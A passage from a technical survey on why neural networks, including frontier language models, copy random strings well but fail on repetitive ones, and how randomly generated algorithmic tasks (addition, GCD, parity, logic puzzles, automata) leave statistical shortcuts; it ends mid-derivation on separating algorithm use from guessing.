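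*Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) includes a task in which the model copies some tokens and ignores random noise tokens placed among them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a study of a language model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, generates new examples throughout training and 256 more for each test. The answer in its recall task, however, is a single bit, so guessing scores 50%. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) trains models on counting and state-tracking sequences of length 128 and tests them at 128, 512 and 2,048. It reports the best of five training runs at each length, which shows what a design can learn but not how reliably it learns it.

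## Why can a model copy random strings and fail on repetitive ones?

A computer program normally copies a string by position, writing each symbol in order and stopping after the last. A language model can instead use context matching, which means searching the input for the last few symbols it wrote and writing the symbol that follows them there. On random strings, both methods almost always produce the same copy, so a perfect score cannot distinguish them. On repetitive strings, context matching fails because the same few symbols appear in several places and different symbols can follow them.

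### Copying by context, one symbol at a time

Suppose the input is "kvxpwd" and a model matches two symbols at a time. It can start by matching the marker that opens the copy with the marker that opens the input. Once it has written "kvx", the last two symbols are "vx", which occur once in the input, just before "p", so the model writes "p". The last two symbols are now "xp", which come before "w", and the model continues this way to the end without having to count.

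Now suppose the input is "qmrzqmtb", where "qm" occurs twice, followed by "r" the first time and "t" the second.

| Written so far | Last two symbols | What follows them in the input | Correct next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| qm | qm | r or t | r |
| qmr | mr | z | z |
| qmrz | rz | q | q |
| qmrzq | zq | m | m |
| qmrzqm | qm | r or t | t |
| qmrzqmt | mt | b | b |

When copying "qmrzqmtb", a model that always uses the earliest match writes "r" again after "qmrzqm" and repeats the same four letters forever. If it always uses the latest match, it writes "qmtb" and stops four letters short. Choosing between the matches at random gives a perfect copy one time in four.

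Matching three symbols would solve the problem, because "zqm" occurs only once and the other "qm" comes right after the opening marker. But a string that repeats longer runs needs a longer context. In a string of 300 b's, every run looks the same unless the context reaches back to the beginning.

Copying by position avoids this fault because the model writes the seventh symbol by looking up the seventh symbol of the input, whatever its neighbours are. But the model must track its position exactly, and one slip can shift every later symbol, as happened when the Neural Turing Machine wrote one vector twice.

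### Why repeats are rare in random strings

For uniform random symbols, it is easy to limit the chance that context matching will meet an ambiguous case. Take any two places in a string of length *L* drawn from *V* symbols. The *n* symbols starting at one place match the *n* symbols starting at the other with probability 1/*V*ⁿ. There are fewer than *L*²/2 pairs of places, and Jelassi and colleagues use the simpler figure of *L*², which gives

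P(some n-gram occurs twice) < *L*² / *V*ⁿ

For 300 random letters and a context of five, the limit is 90,000 / 11,881,376, or just under 0.8%. The true chance is less than half of that, because the formula counts every pair twice. With a context of four, the limit rises to about 20%.

A model needs less context when the alphabet is larger. To keep the limit below 1% for a string of 300 symbols, it needs a context of four symbols if the alphabet has 128, five if it has 26, and 24 if it has two. An experimenter who chooses 128 symbols to lower the guess rate therefore also makes context matching more reliable, so a model can more easily copy the string without keeping track of position.

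### What transformers learn from random strings

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy by context matching, with an error rate no higher than the chance that the string contains a repeated n-gram. The first layer gives each position a compact code for the symbols just before it. The second finds the position in the input whose code matches the most recent output and retrieves the symbol there. For random strings, the necessary context grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, so a small network can copy very long ones.

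A network that can provably use a method may not learn it in training, so the researchers trained transformers, Mamba models and LSTMs to copy uniform random strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The best transformer was still close to perfect at 1,000 symbols. It used an attention scheme called Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads attend only to the last few symbols, which makes short contexts easy to encode.

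Length generalisation is a common test of whether a network has learned an algorithm, and the 2015 experiments on copying relied on it. This transformer passed easily, but a model that matches five letters at a time would pass too, because at most about 4% of random 1,000-letter strings contain any five-letter sequence more than once.

To find out which method the transformer used, Jelassi and colleagues drew uniform random strings and overwrote one run of symbols with a copy of another run from the same string. The same n-gram then occurred twice, usually with different continuations. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four symbols and began to fall at five. On the copying task, the transformer also performed about as well as a perfect five-symbol context matcher. These results are strong evidence that the network used context matching, and the same test can be used on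 other models. However, the researchers had designed Hard-ALiBi with context matching in mind, so other transformers might rely less on context matching.

A related task tests one step of the method on its own. The model reads a string, then a short run taken from it, and must write what came after that run. Transformers trained on strings of up to 30 symbols lost little accuracy at 100, while Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond their training lengths. When the run came before the string instead, both succeeded at every length. They could therefore match a run given in advance, but had difficulty storing the whole string, as expected from the memory-counting argument.

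Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained Pythia and Mamba models web text to copy. Each prompt contained two complete copies of a passage and the first word of a third. Even the smallest Pythia transformer, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

Shuffling the words lowered Pythia's accuracy as well as Mamba's, even though it breaks up repeated phrases and so should make context matching easier, if anything. Pretrained transformers therefore seem to rely partly on familiar word order when they copy ordinary text, and losing it lowered their accuracy more than having fewer repeated phrases raised it.

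### Frontier models and repetitive strings

Much larger models show a similar weakness. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at two reasoning settings each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 with reasoning turned off. The strings were 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 characters long. They consisted of uniform random letters, blocks of one repeated letter averaging 101 characters per block, or a single letter throughout. Each model had to copy 50 strings of each kind at each length, and only perfect copies counted.

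The models copied random strings almost without error, but their accuracy fell on long repetitive ones. Some replies ran far past the end and others stopped too early. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. The researchers had capped replies at 20,000 tokens, which would hold 80,000 b's if the tokenizer grouped them in fours, as one of OpenAI's does. The reply probably ended only because it reached the cap.

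Some failures were empty replies rather than cases where the model lost its place in the string. Qwen3.5 gave empty replies to 69 of the 250 single-letter strings, 43 of the 250 block strings, and none of the random strings. These replies count as failed copies, but they don't show which copying method the model would have used.

Strings of a single letter are also an unusual test of copying. A letter and a count fully describe a string of 300 b's, so storing it takes very little memory, and any model can guess the next letter. The only difficulty is stopping at the right length. A person copying 3,000 b's by eye would probably lose count too.

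Wen and colleagues varied the amount of repetition more gradually. They generated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 a's and b's, repeated it until the string had 1,000 symbols, and then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability *p*. A block of *m* symbols stays intact with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. For blocks of four, flipping 2% of the symbols leaves 92% of the blocks intact, and flipping 25% leaves 32%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus copied 50 strings at each setting. For every model and block length, accuracy fell as the share of intact blocks rose.

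Every string in this test had the same length and used the same two symbols, so neither length nor choice of symbols can explain the trend. The result agrees with context matching, because the symbols before a flipped one occur many times elsewhere, usually followed by the unflipped symbol. But a model might also detect the overall pattern, predict that it continues, and so "correct" the flipped symbols, much as GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own" in the cipher tests. Both explanations predict the same mistakes here. Guo and colleagues' single-letter strings contain no irregularities to correct, so the overlong replies to them must have some other cause, such as miscounting.

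In a broader test, Wen and colleagues evaluated five frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the unbalanced and recursive binary strings described earlier, with lengths of 128 to 4,095 symbols. They also tried a task closer to ordinary work, rewriting 200 to 500 measurements from a simulated oscillation as a Python list. All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. These results show that the problem matters in practice, but they are weaker evidence that repetition causes it because the tests had no uniform random strings for comparison.

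### Random keys and contract clauses

The benchmark in *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) seems to extend the contrast to real documents. Models had to reproduce passages exactly from contracts, scientific articles and program code, and to copy random sequences that look like the private keys used for secure logins. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99.2% of the keys perfectly but only 56.0% of the contract clauses. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent for that model and for two small ones, before and after fine-tuning on examples of the tasks.

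| Model | Random keys | Contracts | Articles | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2 | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 5.7 | 68.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 56.0 | 90.1 | 84.8 | 97.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8 | 19.1 | 41.4 | 96.1 |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 98.0 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 99.6 |

The repeated phrases in contracts may not explain DeepSeek's 43-point gap, because the tasks differ in several other ways. In the key task, the model reproduces a sequence that is easy to recognise. In the contract task, it has to work out which clauses the request refers to, decide where each one ends, keep the headings and numbering, and put the text into a JSON object, which has its own rules for quotation marks and line breaks. A model could copy every word of a clause correctly and still fail because it left out the heading.

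The JSON requirement alone can make a copying method fail. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that forces a model to output only text found in the source. It scored zero on contracts with all three small models they tested, because the copied clauses had to be inside JSON strings.

Fine-tuning also suggests that copying itself was not the main obstacle. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 5.7% to 90.1% on contracts, but only from 53.6% to 56.0% on random keys. Its ability to copy a long unfamiliar string barely changed, so most of the gain on contracts probably came from learning which text to return and how to present it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a far stronger model, and its errors on contracts may have a different mix of causes.

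The order of difficulty differs between models. Before fine-tuning, Ministral-8B copied 96.1% of the code passages but only 42.8% of the keys. Code is more predictable than a key, so a language prior may have helped, but the code passages may have been easier for other reasons, such as length.

The individual errors also have varied causes, and neither of the following two requires a repeated n-gram. In one random key, a model wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". A preference for familiar text does not explain this, since "IPv" is the usual spelling in computing. When copying from an article, the model stopped after a sentence that looked like a natural ending, although the requested passage continued.

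### Why position is hard to use

Transformers rely on context matching, even where it is unreliable, instead of copying by position. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how most of them represent position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. This makes it easy to learn a rule such as "look five places back".

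In copying, the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string. If three separator tokens stand between the input and the copy, each copied symbol is 13 places after its source in a string of 10 symbols and 103 places after it in a string of 100. To copy by position, the network has to compute the length, or at least its distance from a fixed marker, and adjust how far back it reads. It doesn't have to do either if it matches the last few symbols instead.

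Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer whose position information depends only on distance can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. A two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy by position up to some maximum length, which increases as its weights are allowed to grow. Larger transformers could therefore copy by position, but the researchers conclude that training tends to lead them to a different method.

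The researchers suspect that the model mixes two methods, counting from a fixed point and matching context. In a small two-layer model, some of the first layer's attention went to the markers around the input, as counting would require, and some formed the diagonal patterns typical of context matching. When the model copied one string wrongly, the last layer attended to the correct symbol but also, at regular intervals, to wrong symbols nearby. These attention patterns come from individual examples, and they do not by themselves establish what determined the output.

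A more direct test changed only the position encoding. The researchers' alternative, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and column number and starts a new row after every line break. If the input and the copy are on separate lines, the source of each symbol is always in the row above, at a fixed column offset, however long the string is. The researchers pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on unbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table gives the models' accuracy on new unbalanced strings.

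| Length | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

These figures mainly show better length generalisation. The results on recursive strings, which were not part of the fine-tuning, are stronger evidence about repetition. The paper reports 2D-RoPE's accuracy on recursive strings of about 1,000 symbols as 100% in one table and 66% in another, but ordinary RoPE is below 22% in both. In a separate test, replacing the line break with an asterisk removed most of 2D-RoPE's advantage, as expected if the advantage came from aligning the rows.

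The experiment shows that position encoding can cause failures like those of the frontier models. Position encoding may also cause the failures of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is less certain because their developers have not published the details of their architectures.

### Losing count in a long run

A model can also lose track of the length of a string of one repeated letter, which Guo and colleagues trace to how attention combines information. An attention head returns a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions. If those vectors are all the same, their average is the same whether there are 300 of them or 301. Some information about length can survive in the weight given to a special marker at the start. If a head spread its attention evenly over one marker and 300 b's, the marker would receive 1/301 of the weight, and one more b would reduce that to 1/302. The two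 values differ by a third of one per cent, which rounding can erase.

The researchers turn this into a theorem about transformers with no position encoding, or with certain encodings that only adjust attention according to distance. Once a run is long enough, adding one more identical letter does not change the model's next prediction. If such a model correctly writes the last "b" in a long run, its next prediction must also be "b", and so must every one after that. The model therefore either makes a mistake before the end of the run or never stops.

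The theorem does not cover RoPE. Its guarantee also applies only to very long runs, since with 16-bit numbers the threshold is at least 65,536 letters for each layer of the network. Real models may miscount much shorter runs, but the theorem alone cannot explain a failure on 300 b's.

Guo and colleagues filled part of this gap by training small transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, 90% of them repetitive, with five standard ways of handling position. Near the maximum training length, none of the five methods averaged more than 26% on strings of a single letter. The three RoPE models' scores varied widely, so their average of 25.7% is a rough estimate.

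Another design, with only two layers, perfectly copied every kind of string up to 2,000 letters long. It records each symbol's distance from the nearest opening marker as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Position 300, for example, has the remainders 0, 6, 3 and 1, and position 301 has 1, 0, 4 and 2. Two positions less than 5,005 (5 × 7 × 11 × 13) places apart never share all four remainders. The design stores these remainders in the vectors that attention returns, so averaging over identical letters does not remove them.

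Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, this model's average accuracy was 98.0% on random strings, 99.6% on block strings and 99.8% on single-letter strings. Repetition no longer made copying harder, and random strings were slightly harder than the others. Just beyond 5,005 letters, accuracy dropped sharply on the random and block strings. This is good evidence that the model copied by position, since nothing about the surrounding letters changes at that length.

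The researchers also moved the same rotations to the part of attention that controls which positions the model attends to. At 2,000 letters, that version scored zero on all three kinds of string. On single-letter strings, it predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end. In all these small-model tests, the network received the correct earlier letters at each step, so one error could not cause others.

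### What uniform training strings leave unlearned

The choice of training strings also affects which method a network learns. Wen and colleagues' small transformers did poorly on unbalanced strings after training on uniform ones. The same kinds of transformer, trained on unbalanced strings instead, copied uniform, unbalanced and recursive strings almost perfectly, though still only up to about the training length.

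Repeated runs of symbols are a likely explanation. In a uniform binary string, two separate runs of 20 symbols match with a probability of about one in a million. If one symbol appears 95% of the time, that probability rises to (0.95² + 0.05²)²⁰, or about 14%. A network that finds its place by matching 20 symbols will therefore make almost no errors on uniform training strings, so training will barely change it. On unbalanced strings, the same network will often match the wrong run and copy from the wrong position.

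Knowing likely text thus doesn't help a model copy uniform random strings, but context matching alone is almost always enough to copy them. If the intended algorithm copies any string, whatever its symbols, then context matching is a shortcut, and a perfect score on uniform strings does not rule it out.

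## What other regularities survive in randomly generated tasks?

In a copying task, the output is as random as the input, but a model can still succeed by matching repeated runs of symbols. Most other algorithmic tasks compute something from the input, and the answer can be far more predictable than the symbols it depends on. Random generation can also leave out the cases that distinguish the intended algorithm from a simpler rule, or reveal the answer through a feature such as problem size. These regularities do not come from language, so replacing words with random symbols does not remove them.

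### Predictable answers from random inputs

The AND of ten bits is 1 only if all ten bits are 1. For random bits the answer is 0 in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, so a model that always writes 0 scores 99.9% without reading the input.

Sorting has a milder form of the same problem. A string of 64 random letters contains at least one "a" with probability

1 − (25/26)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.92

so a model that starts every sorted string with "a" gets the first letter right 92% of the time. The middle of the string is harder to guess, but "m" is still right about 24% of the time for the 32nd letter, six times the rate for a random letter. If the model sees the correct earlier letters as it writes, it can simply repeat the last one. A sorted string of this length contains about 24 different letters on average, so roughly 64% of its letters are the same as the one before.

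Parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, does not have this problem. The answer is yes for half of all strings. Reading all but one of the bits gives no information about the answer, because the remaining bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the two values give opposite answers. A model that ignores even one bit therefore scores 50% on average, whatever it does with the others.

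Arithmetic on random numbers can be as lopsided as AND. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two random whole numbers is *k* with probability close to

P(GCD = *k*) = 6 / (π²*k*²)

which gives 61% for a GCD of 1 and 15% for a GCD of 2. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers on random pairs of numbers up to a million. He then tested them on new random pairs and on a second set in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. With numbers written in base 10, the model got 84.7% of the random pairs right but only 13 of the 100 GCDs. In base 31, it scored 61% and knew two GCDs, 1 and 31.

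Charton could describe almost every answer with one rule. The model learns a short list of divisors, mostly ones it can recognise from a number's last digits, and answers with the largest one that divides both numbers. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5 but not by 3, so the model gives 5 for pairs whose GCD is 15 and 1 for pairs whose GCD is 7. The best of these models, in base 420, reached 96.8% accuracy on random pairs with 38 correct GCDs out of 100.

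The accuracy measure can hide a similar weakness. In one common test of counting, a model predicts strings made of *n* a's followed by *n* b's, one symbol at a time. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, point out that once the b's have begun, a model that always predicts "b" makes only one mistake, at the end of the string. For *n* = 100, it would score 99% on that part without counting anything, but its exact-match accuracy would be zero.

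### Long carries and the Neural GPU

Even when the answers are well spread out, random draws may rarely include the cases that test the algorithm. Adding 55,555 and 44,446 gives 100,001 and requires carrying from the units column all the way to the left. If the final 6 were a 4, the sum would be 99,999, so changing one digit at the right can change every digit of the answer.

A carry passes through a column only if the column's digits add up to 9. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a run of *k* such columns has probability 1/10ᵏ at any given place. In binary, a column needs one 0 and one 1, which gives 1/2ᵏ. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) measured the carry chains in random 50-digit sums and found that lengths up to four accounted for 99.8% of the distribution. A model that works out each digit from its own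 column and a few columns to the right would therefore get nearly every digit right.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found networks that behaved much like this. The Neural GPU applies the same small local operation repeatedly, more times for longer inputs, and was known for learning to multiply numbers far longer than those in its training data. The researchers trained it to add numbers of up to 20 digits and tested it on numbers of up to 100, counting a sum as wrong if any digit was wrong. On uniform random numbers, the trained models got more than 99% of the sums right. But binary models typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places, and most decimal models became unreliable after about six.

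Random tests were very unlikely to reveal this, because fewer than one random 100-digit sum in 10,000 contains a run of six columns that are all nines. Such a run could begin at any of 95 places, and the probability of one at each place is one in a million.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition model 1,121 times with different random seeds, and recorded the carry length at which each version began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the versions, this was between seven and nine digits. About 5% reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. They extrapolated that it would take about 200 million attempts to find a model that could carry across 1,000 digits.

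Models trained to multiply random numbers can fail on inputs that look much easier. One model had an error rate below 1% on pairs of random 100-digit numbers and correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but it returned a long string of wrong digits when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One trained model failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits padded in this way. A random string of 100 digits begins with 99 zeros once in 10⁹⁹ draws, so the model would never have seen one in training. Models trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs, which suggests that averaging several models would remove those errors. However, they all failed on long carries.

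Results from later experiments with transformers depend largely on whether the model writes the sum from the left, as people do, or from the units upwards. Starting with the units, it needs only the current column and one carry to write each digit. Starting from the left, it must work out how far every carry will travel before it writes anything. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023), models that wrote the units first still handled longer sums when the carry chains were longer than any in training, while models that wrote from the left did not.

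But long carries do not explain every failure. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that nearly all of a model's errors on 20-digit sums came in sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row. This is weak evidence, because a random 20-digit sum has about ten carries and nearly all such sums fit this description. The paper also found that additional carries or longer runs made no further difference. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), errors on long sums were no more closely linked to sums with carries than to sums without them.

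### Features that track the answer

The logic puzzles of Zhang and colleagues use adjectives that carry no meaning, so knowledge of English cannot help. BERT still learned statistical features of the puzzles, and it did much worse when the researchers switched from one of their two methods of generating puzzles to the other.

In their first method, the researchers randomly drew the numbers of predicates (the adjectives that can be true or false), facts and rules before filling in the rest of each puzzle. If they had made every possible puzzle equally likely instead, more than 99.99% of the puzzles would have had the maximum of 30 predicates and 120 rules, because there are vastly more ways to build a large puzzle than a small one.

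Puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true" under either method, and this would also hold if every puzzle were equally likely. Rule length matters too, since a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many puzzles as they needed and discarded some until "true" and "false" were about equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The table shows percentage accuracy on puzzles that need six reasoning steps.

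| Training puzzles | Tested on first method | Tested on first method, balanced | Tested on second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| First method, balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The ordinary model's accuracy fell seven points when the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, so the model had probably been relying on that number. Training on balanced puzzles raised accuracy on the second method's puzzles by about 11 points. But a model trained on the second method's puzzles scores 99% on them, so the number of rules can explain only part of the failure.

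Removing several features together quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a share *p* of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "true". To balance them, one has to discard "true" puzzles until only as many remain as there are "false" ones, which leaves a share 2(1 − *p*) of the original set. The number of puzzles to generate therefore grows by a factor of

1 / (2(1 − *p*))

Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true and the factor is about 5.5. Restricting these to a certain narrow range of average rule length raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Also requiring exactly 58 rules raises them to 99.1% and 55.6. These figures are minimums, since other combinations may be more lopsided.

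Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is infeasible, because they are countless and some are too complex for a person to think of. The calculation supports this for a generator that works by discarding puzzles. It does not rule out a generator that builds balanced puzzles directly, although its designer would still have to know which features to balance. *RobustLR* (2022), a later test of logical reasoning, partly did this by adding negation to the puzzles, which let its designers control the proportions of "true" and "false" exactly. For a third answer, "unknown", they still had to generate extra puzzles and discard the unbalanced ones.

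### When the generator has to know the answer

For very hard problems, having to label each example correctly limits which examples a generator can produce. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove this for NP-hard problems with yes-or-no answers. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP. One NP-hard problem is deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long logical formula. A satisfying assignment proves a "yes", but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every "no". The result assumes that NP is different from coNP, the class in which every "no" has a short, quickly checkable proof. Most computer scientists believe this, but no one has proved it.

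If a fast program flips coins and outputs an example with its correct label, anyone with a record of the flips can rerun it and get the same example and label. The record is therefore a short proof that the label is right. If the program could produce every possible example, every "no" would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. Assuming NP and coNP differ, there are some examples the program cannot produce. The examples it can produce form a problem in both NP and coNP, which is not NP-hard under that assumption. A model could solve this problem perfectly without being able to solve the original one.

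The proof does not apply to copying, sorting or addition, because a fast program can compute the right answer for any input. It also does not apply when a slow but exact solver labels the examples, though the designers may then be unable to label enough of them. The proof does not show how many examples are missing or how easy the rest are. Yehuda and colleagues construct one extreme problem in which the first bit of nearly every long example gives the answer, whichever fast generator produced it. They suspect that many practical problems have a weaker form of this fault.

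The task in their experiment was to decide whether the results of one database query always include the results of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact solver, then made 99 variants of each pair using changes that preserve the answer. LSTMs trained on this data scored 94.2% on new pairs generated the same way. Accuracy was lower on all 537 million pairs of a certain small size, even though always answering "no" would score above 90% there. It was lower still on large pairs taken directly from the solver, without variants.

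The experiment is a good reason not to test a model only on data from the generator used to train it, but it is not really evidence for the theorem. The theorem is about problems that grow without limit, and it implies nothing about queries of a fixed size. The models may have failed because the variants resembled one another, or because the pairs in the last test were all large.

### Right answers by a shallower route

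A model can also get the right answers through a different computation from the one the designer intended. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that update their state as they read each symbol. Parity is the simplest case, with one state for an even number of 1s so far and another for an odd number. The obvious procedure updates the state once per symbol, which takes *T* steps for a string of length *T*. A transformer with a few layers cannot perform that many sequential steps.

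A transformer does not have to apply an automaton's state updates one at a time. Two successive updates combine into a single change of state, two of these combined changes merge into a larger one, and so on. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can therefore simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, *T*. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. To compute parity, for example, one layer can count the 1s by attending equally to every position and then check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues call any solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than *T*.

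For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 training runs produced a transformer that scored above 99% on new random strings. The transformers had up to 16 layers and were trained on random strings of length 100. Training used at most a million strings, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the models cannot have memorised the answers.

A model that correctly counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd or even solves every parity problem. This algorithm differs from step-by-step updating, but it would be a shortcut in the usual, negative sense only if the designer wanted to test step-by-step updating in particular. Liu and colleagues (2023) say on their project page that the shortcuts they study are desirable because they need fewer sequential steps.

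The solutions that the transformers actually learned were less reliable. In one test, the researchers trained a model on random strings of 40 bits. Odd and even numbers of ones are equally common in such strings, but the totals cluster around 20, and only one string in 900 has 30 or more ones. The model did well on strings with close to 20 ones and much worse as the number moved away from 20. It had probably learned which of the totals it had seen were odd, without learning a general rule for oddness, which would be a shortcut in the negative sense.

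Strings with few ones also caused errors, although the model must have seen small counts at the start of every training string. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate each position with a certain count. Shifting the positions at random during training made these errors much rarer. Training the model to write out each state before computing the next removed all the failures. However, the model then needs one step per symbol again and loses the speed of the shallower method.

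### Balancing, oversampling and adding generators

The most direct remedy for lopsided answers is to make each answer equally common. For the AND of ten bits, only one string has the answer 1, so half of a balanced test would consist of that string repeated. A model could then be right 75% of the time by copying a single bit, or 94% of the time by taking the AND of three bits. Even when the answers are balanced, part of the input can still help predict them, which is not true of parity.

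Training on fully balanced answers can make a weak model's behaviour erratic. When Charton trained a base-10 model with every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common, its accuracy on random pairs was 81% at one checkpoint and 6% at the next. The model could not distinguish pairs with a GCD of 1 from pairs with a GCD of 3, 7 or 9, so it gave them all the same answer. With ordinary random pairs, the model settles on 1, by far the most common answer in this group. With balanced pairs, no answer is better than the others, and the model's choice kept changing. The model could correctly predict 14 GCDs at both checkpoints, so its accuracy fell only because it stopped answering 1 for this group.

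Partial balance worked better. Charton made each GCD *k* appear in proportion to 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*² and included many more small numbers in the inputs. The best models then learned 91 of the 100 GCDs. But in base 2, accuracy on random pairs fell to 16.5% because the training data had too few pairs with a GCD of 1 for the model to learn that case. Random inputs also produce too many small remainders when the task is to find the remainder after dividing a power of one number by another. For that task, *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) tests full balance, with remainders drawn uniformly, with and without a larger share of small numbers in the inputs.

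To cover rare cases, designers can choose a difficulty first and then draw an example of that difficulty. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* did this for addition by choosing the length of the carry chain uniformly and then drawing a random sum with a chain of that length. Models that wrote the answer from the left could then handle longer sums, even with hard carries. But designers have to know which cases are hard. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) devoted 60% of its training data to special cases, some of which the researchers found only because early models got them wrong. For example, one model answered "−000000" when it subtracted a number from itself.

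Oversampling may also extend a model's range only as far as the new examples reach. When Price and colleagues added sums with long carries to the Neural GPU's training data, the model usually managed carries of 20 digits, the longest that fitted in a training example, but not of 30. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found a similar limit in a task where the model must choose the next step on a path through a network of points. Looking one or two steps ahead is usually enough in random networks, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. A model trained on an equal mix of lookahead distances was nearly perfect. When the training examples required looking at most 12 steps ahead, the model could manage 13 and 14 steps but no more.

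Hard examples can make a model more likely to learn a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which points in a random 20-point network are connected by a path. The models were almost perfect on new random networks but failed on nearly every network made of two separate chains or two separate clusters. They predicted a connection whenever both points had many links, which is usually right in random networks.

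Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can follow paths of up to 3ᴸ links, but no longer. It cannot handle networks with longer paths, so training on them rewards the rule about links instead. When the researchers removed those networks from the training data, both the simplified and the standard transformers became much better at unfamiliar networks. This remedy meant knowing the model's limit in advance and giving up on problems beyond it.

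Using several generators only partly protects against the quirks of any one of them. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of puzzles from both of their generators, and it scored at least 95.6% on new puzzles from the mixture at every depth. They then changed the second generator slightly so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy on six-step puzzles dropped to 55.2%.

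An extra generator is more useful as a test, where it can expose a shortcut even if it cannot prevent one. Recent studies of addition use it this way. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tests models on at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain. Models that wrote the units first stayed nearly perfect on chains of up to 20, while those that wrote from the left fell to 80%. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tests models that had learned to add two, three or four random numbers below 1,000 on sums with the largest possible carries, closely related numbers, and totals near a change in digit count. The models remained generally accurate, though less so with more numbers to add, and had the most trouble with the large carries and the totals near a change in digit count.

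## How can a gain in accuracy be traced to the intended mechanism?

Suppose an old model gets 60% of the letters right when it copies English text, and a new model gets 70%. The new model may carry out the copying procedure on more letters, or it may guess better where the procedure fails. The simplest way to describe the two possibilities is

*A* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*

where *A* is the accuracy, *m* is the share of letters that the intended algorithm solves, and *g* is the guess rate on the rest. Different combinations of *m* and *g* give the same accuracy.

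| Model | *m* | *g* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| New, if it copies more | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| New, if it guesses better | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.70 |

The score is 0.70 in both cases, although the share of copied letters doubles in one and stays the same in the other. A score of 0.70 is consistent with any value of *m* from 0 to 0.7.

Both quantities can also rise together, for example to *m* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.571. Even if we knew these values, we could not divide the ten-point gain uniquely between copying and guessing. If we count the change in *m* first, copying accounts for 5 points and guessing for 5. If we count the change in *g* first, copying accounts for 4.3 points and guessing for 5.7. The order matters because every extra letter the model copies leaves one fewer to guess.

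With uniform random symbols and a rule such as copying or reversal, *g* is 1/*V*, so one can solve for *m*:

*m* = (*A* − 1/*V*) / (1 − 1/*V*)

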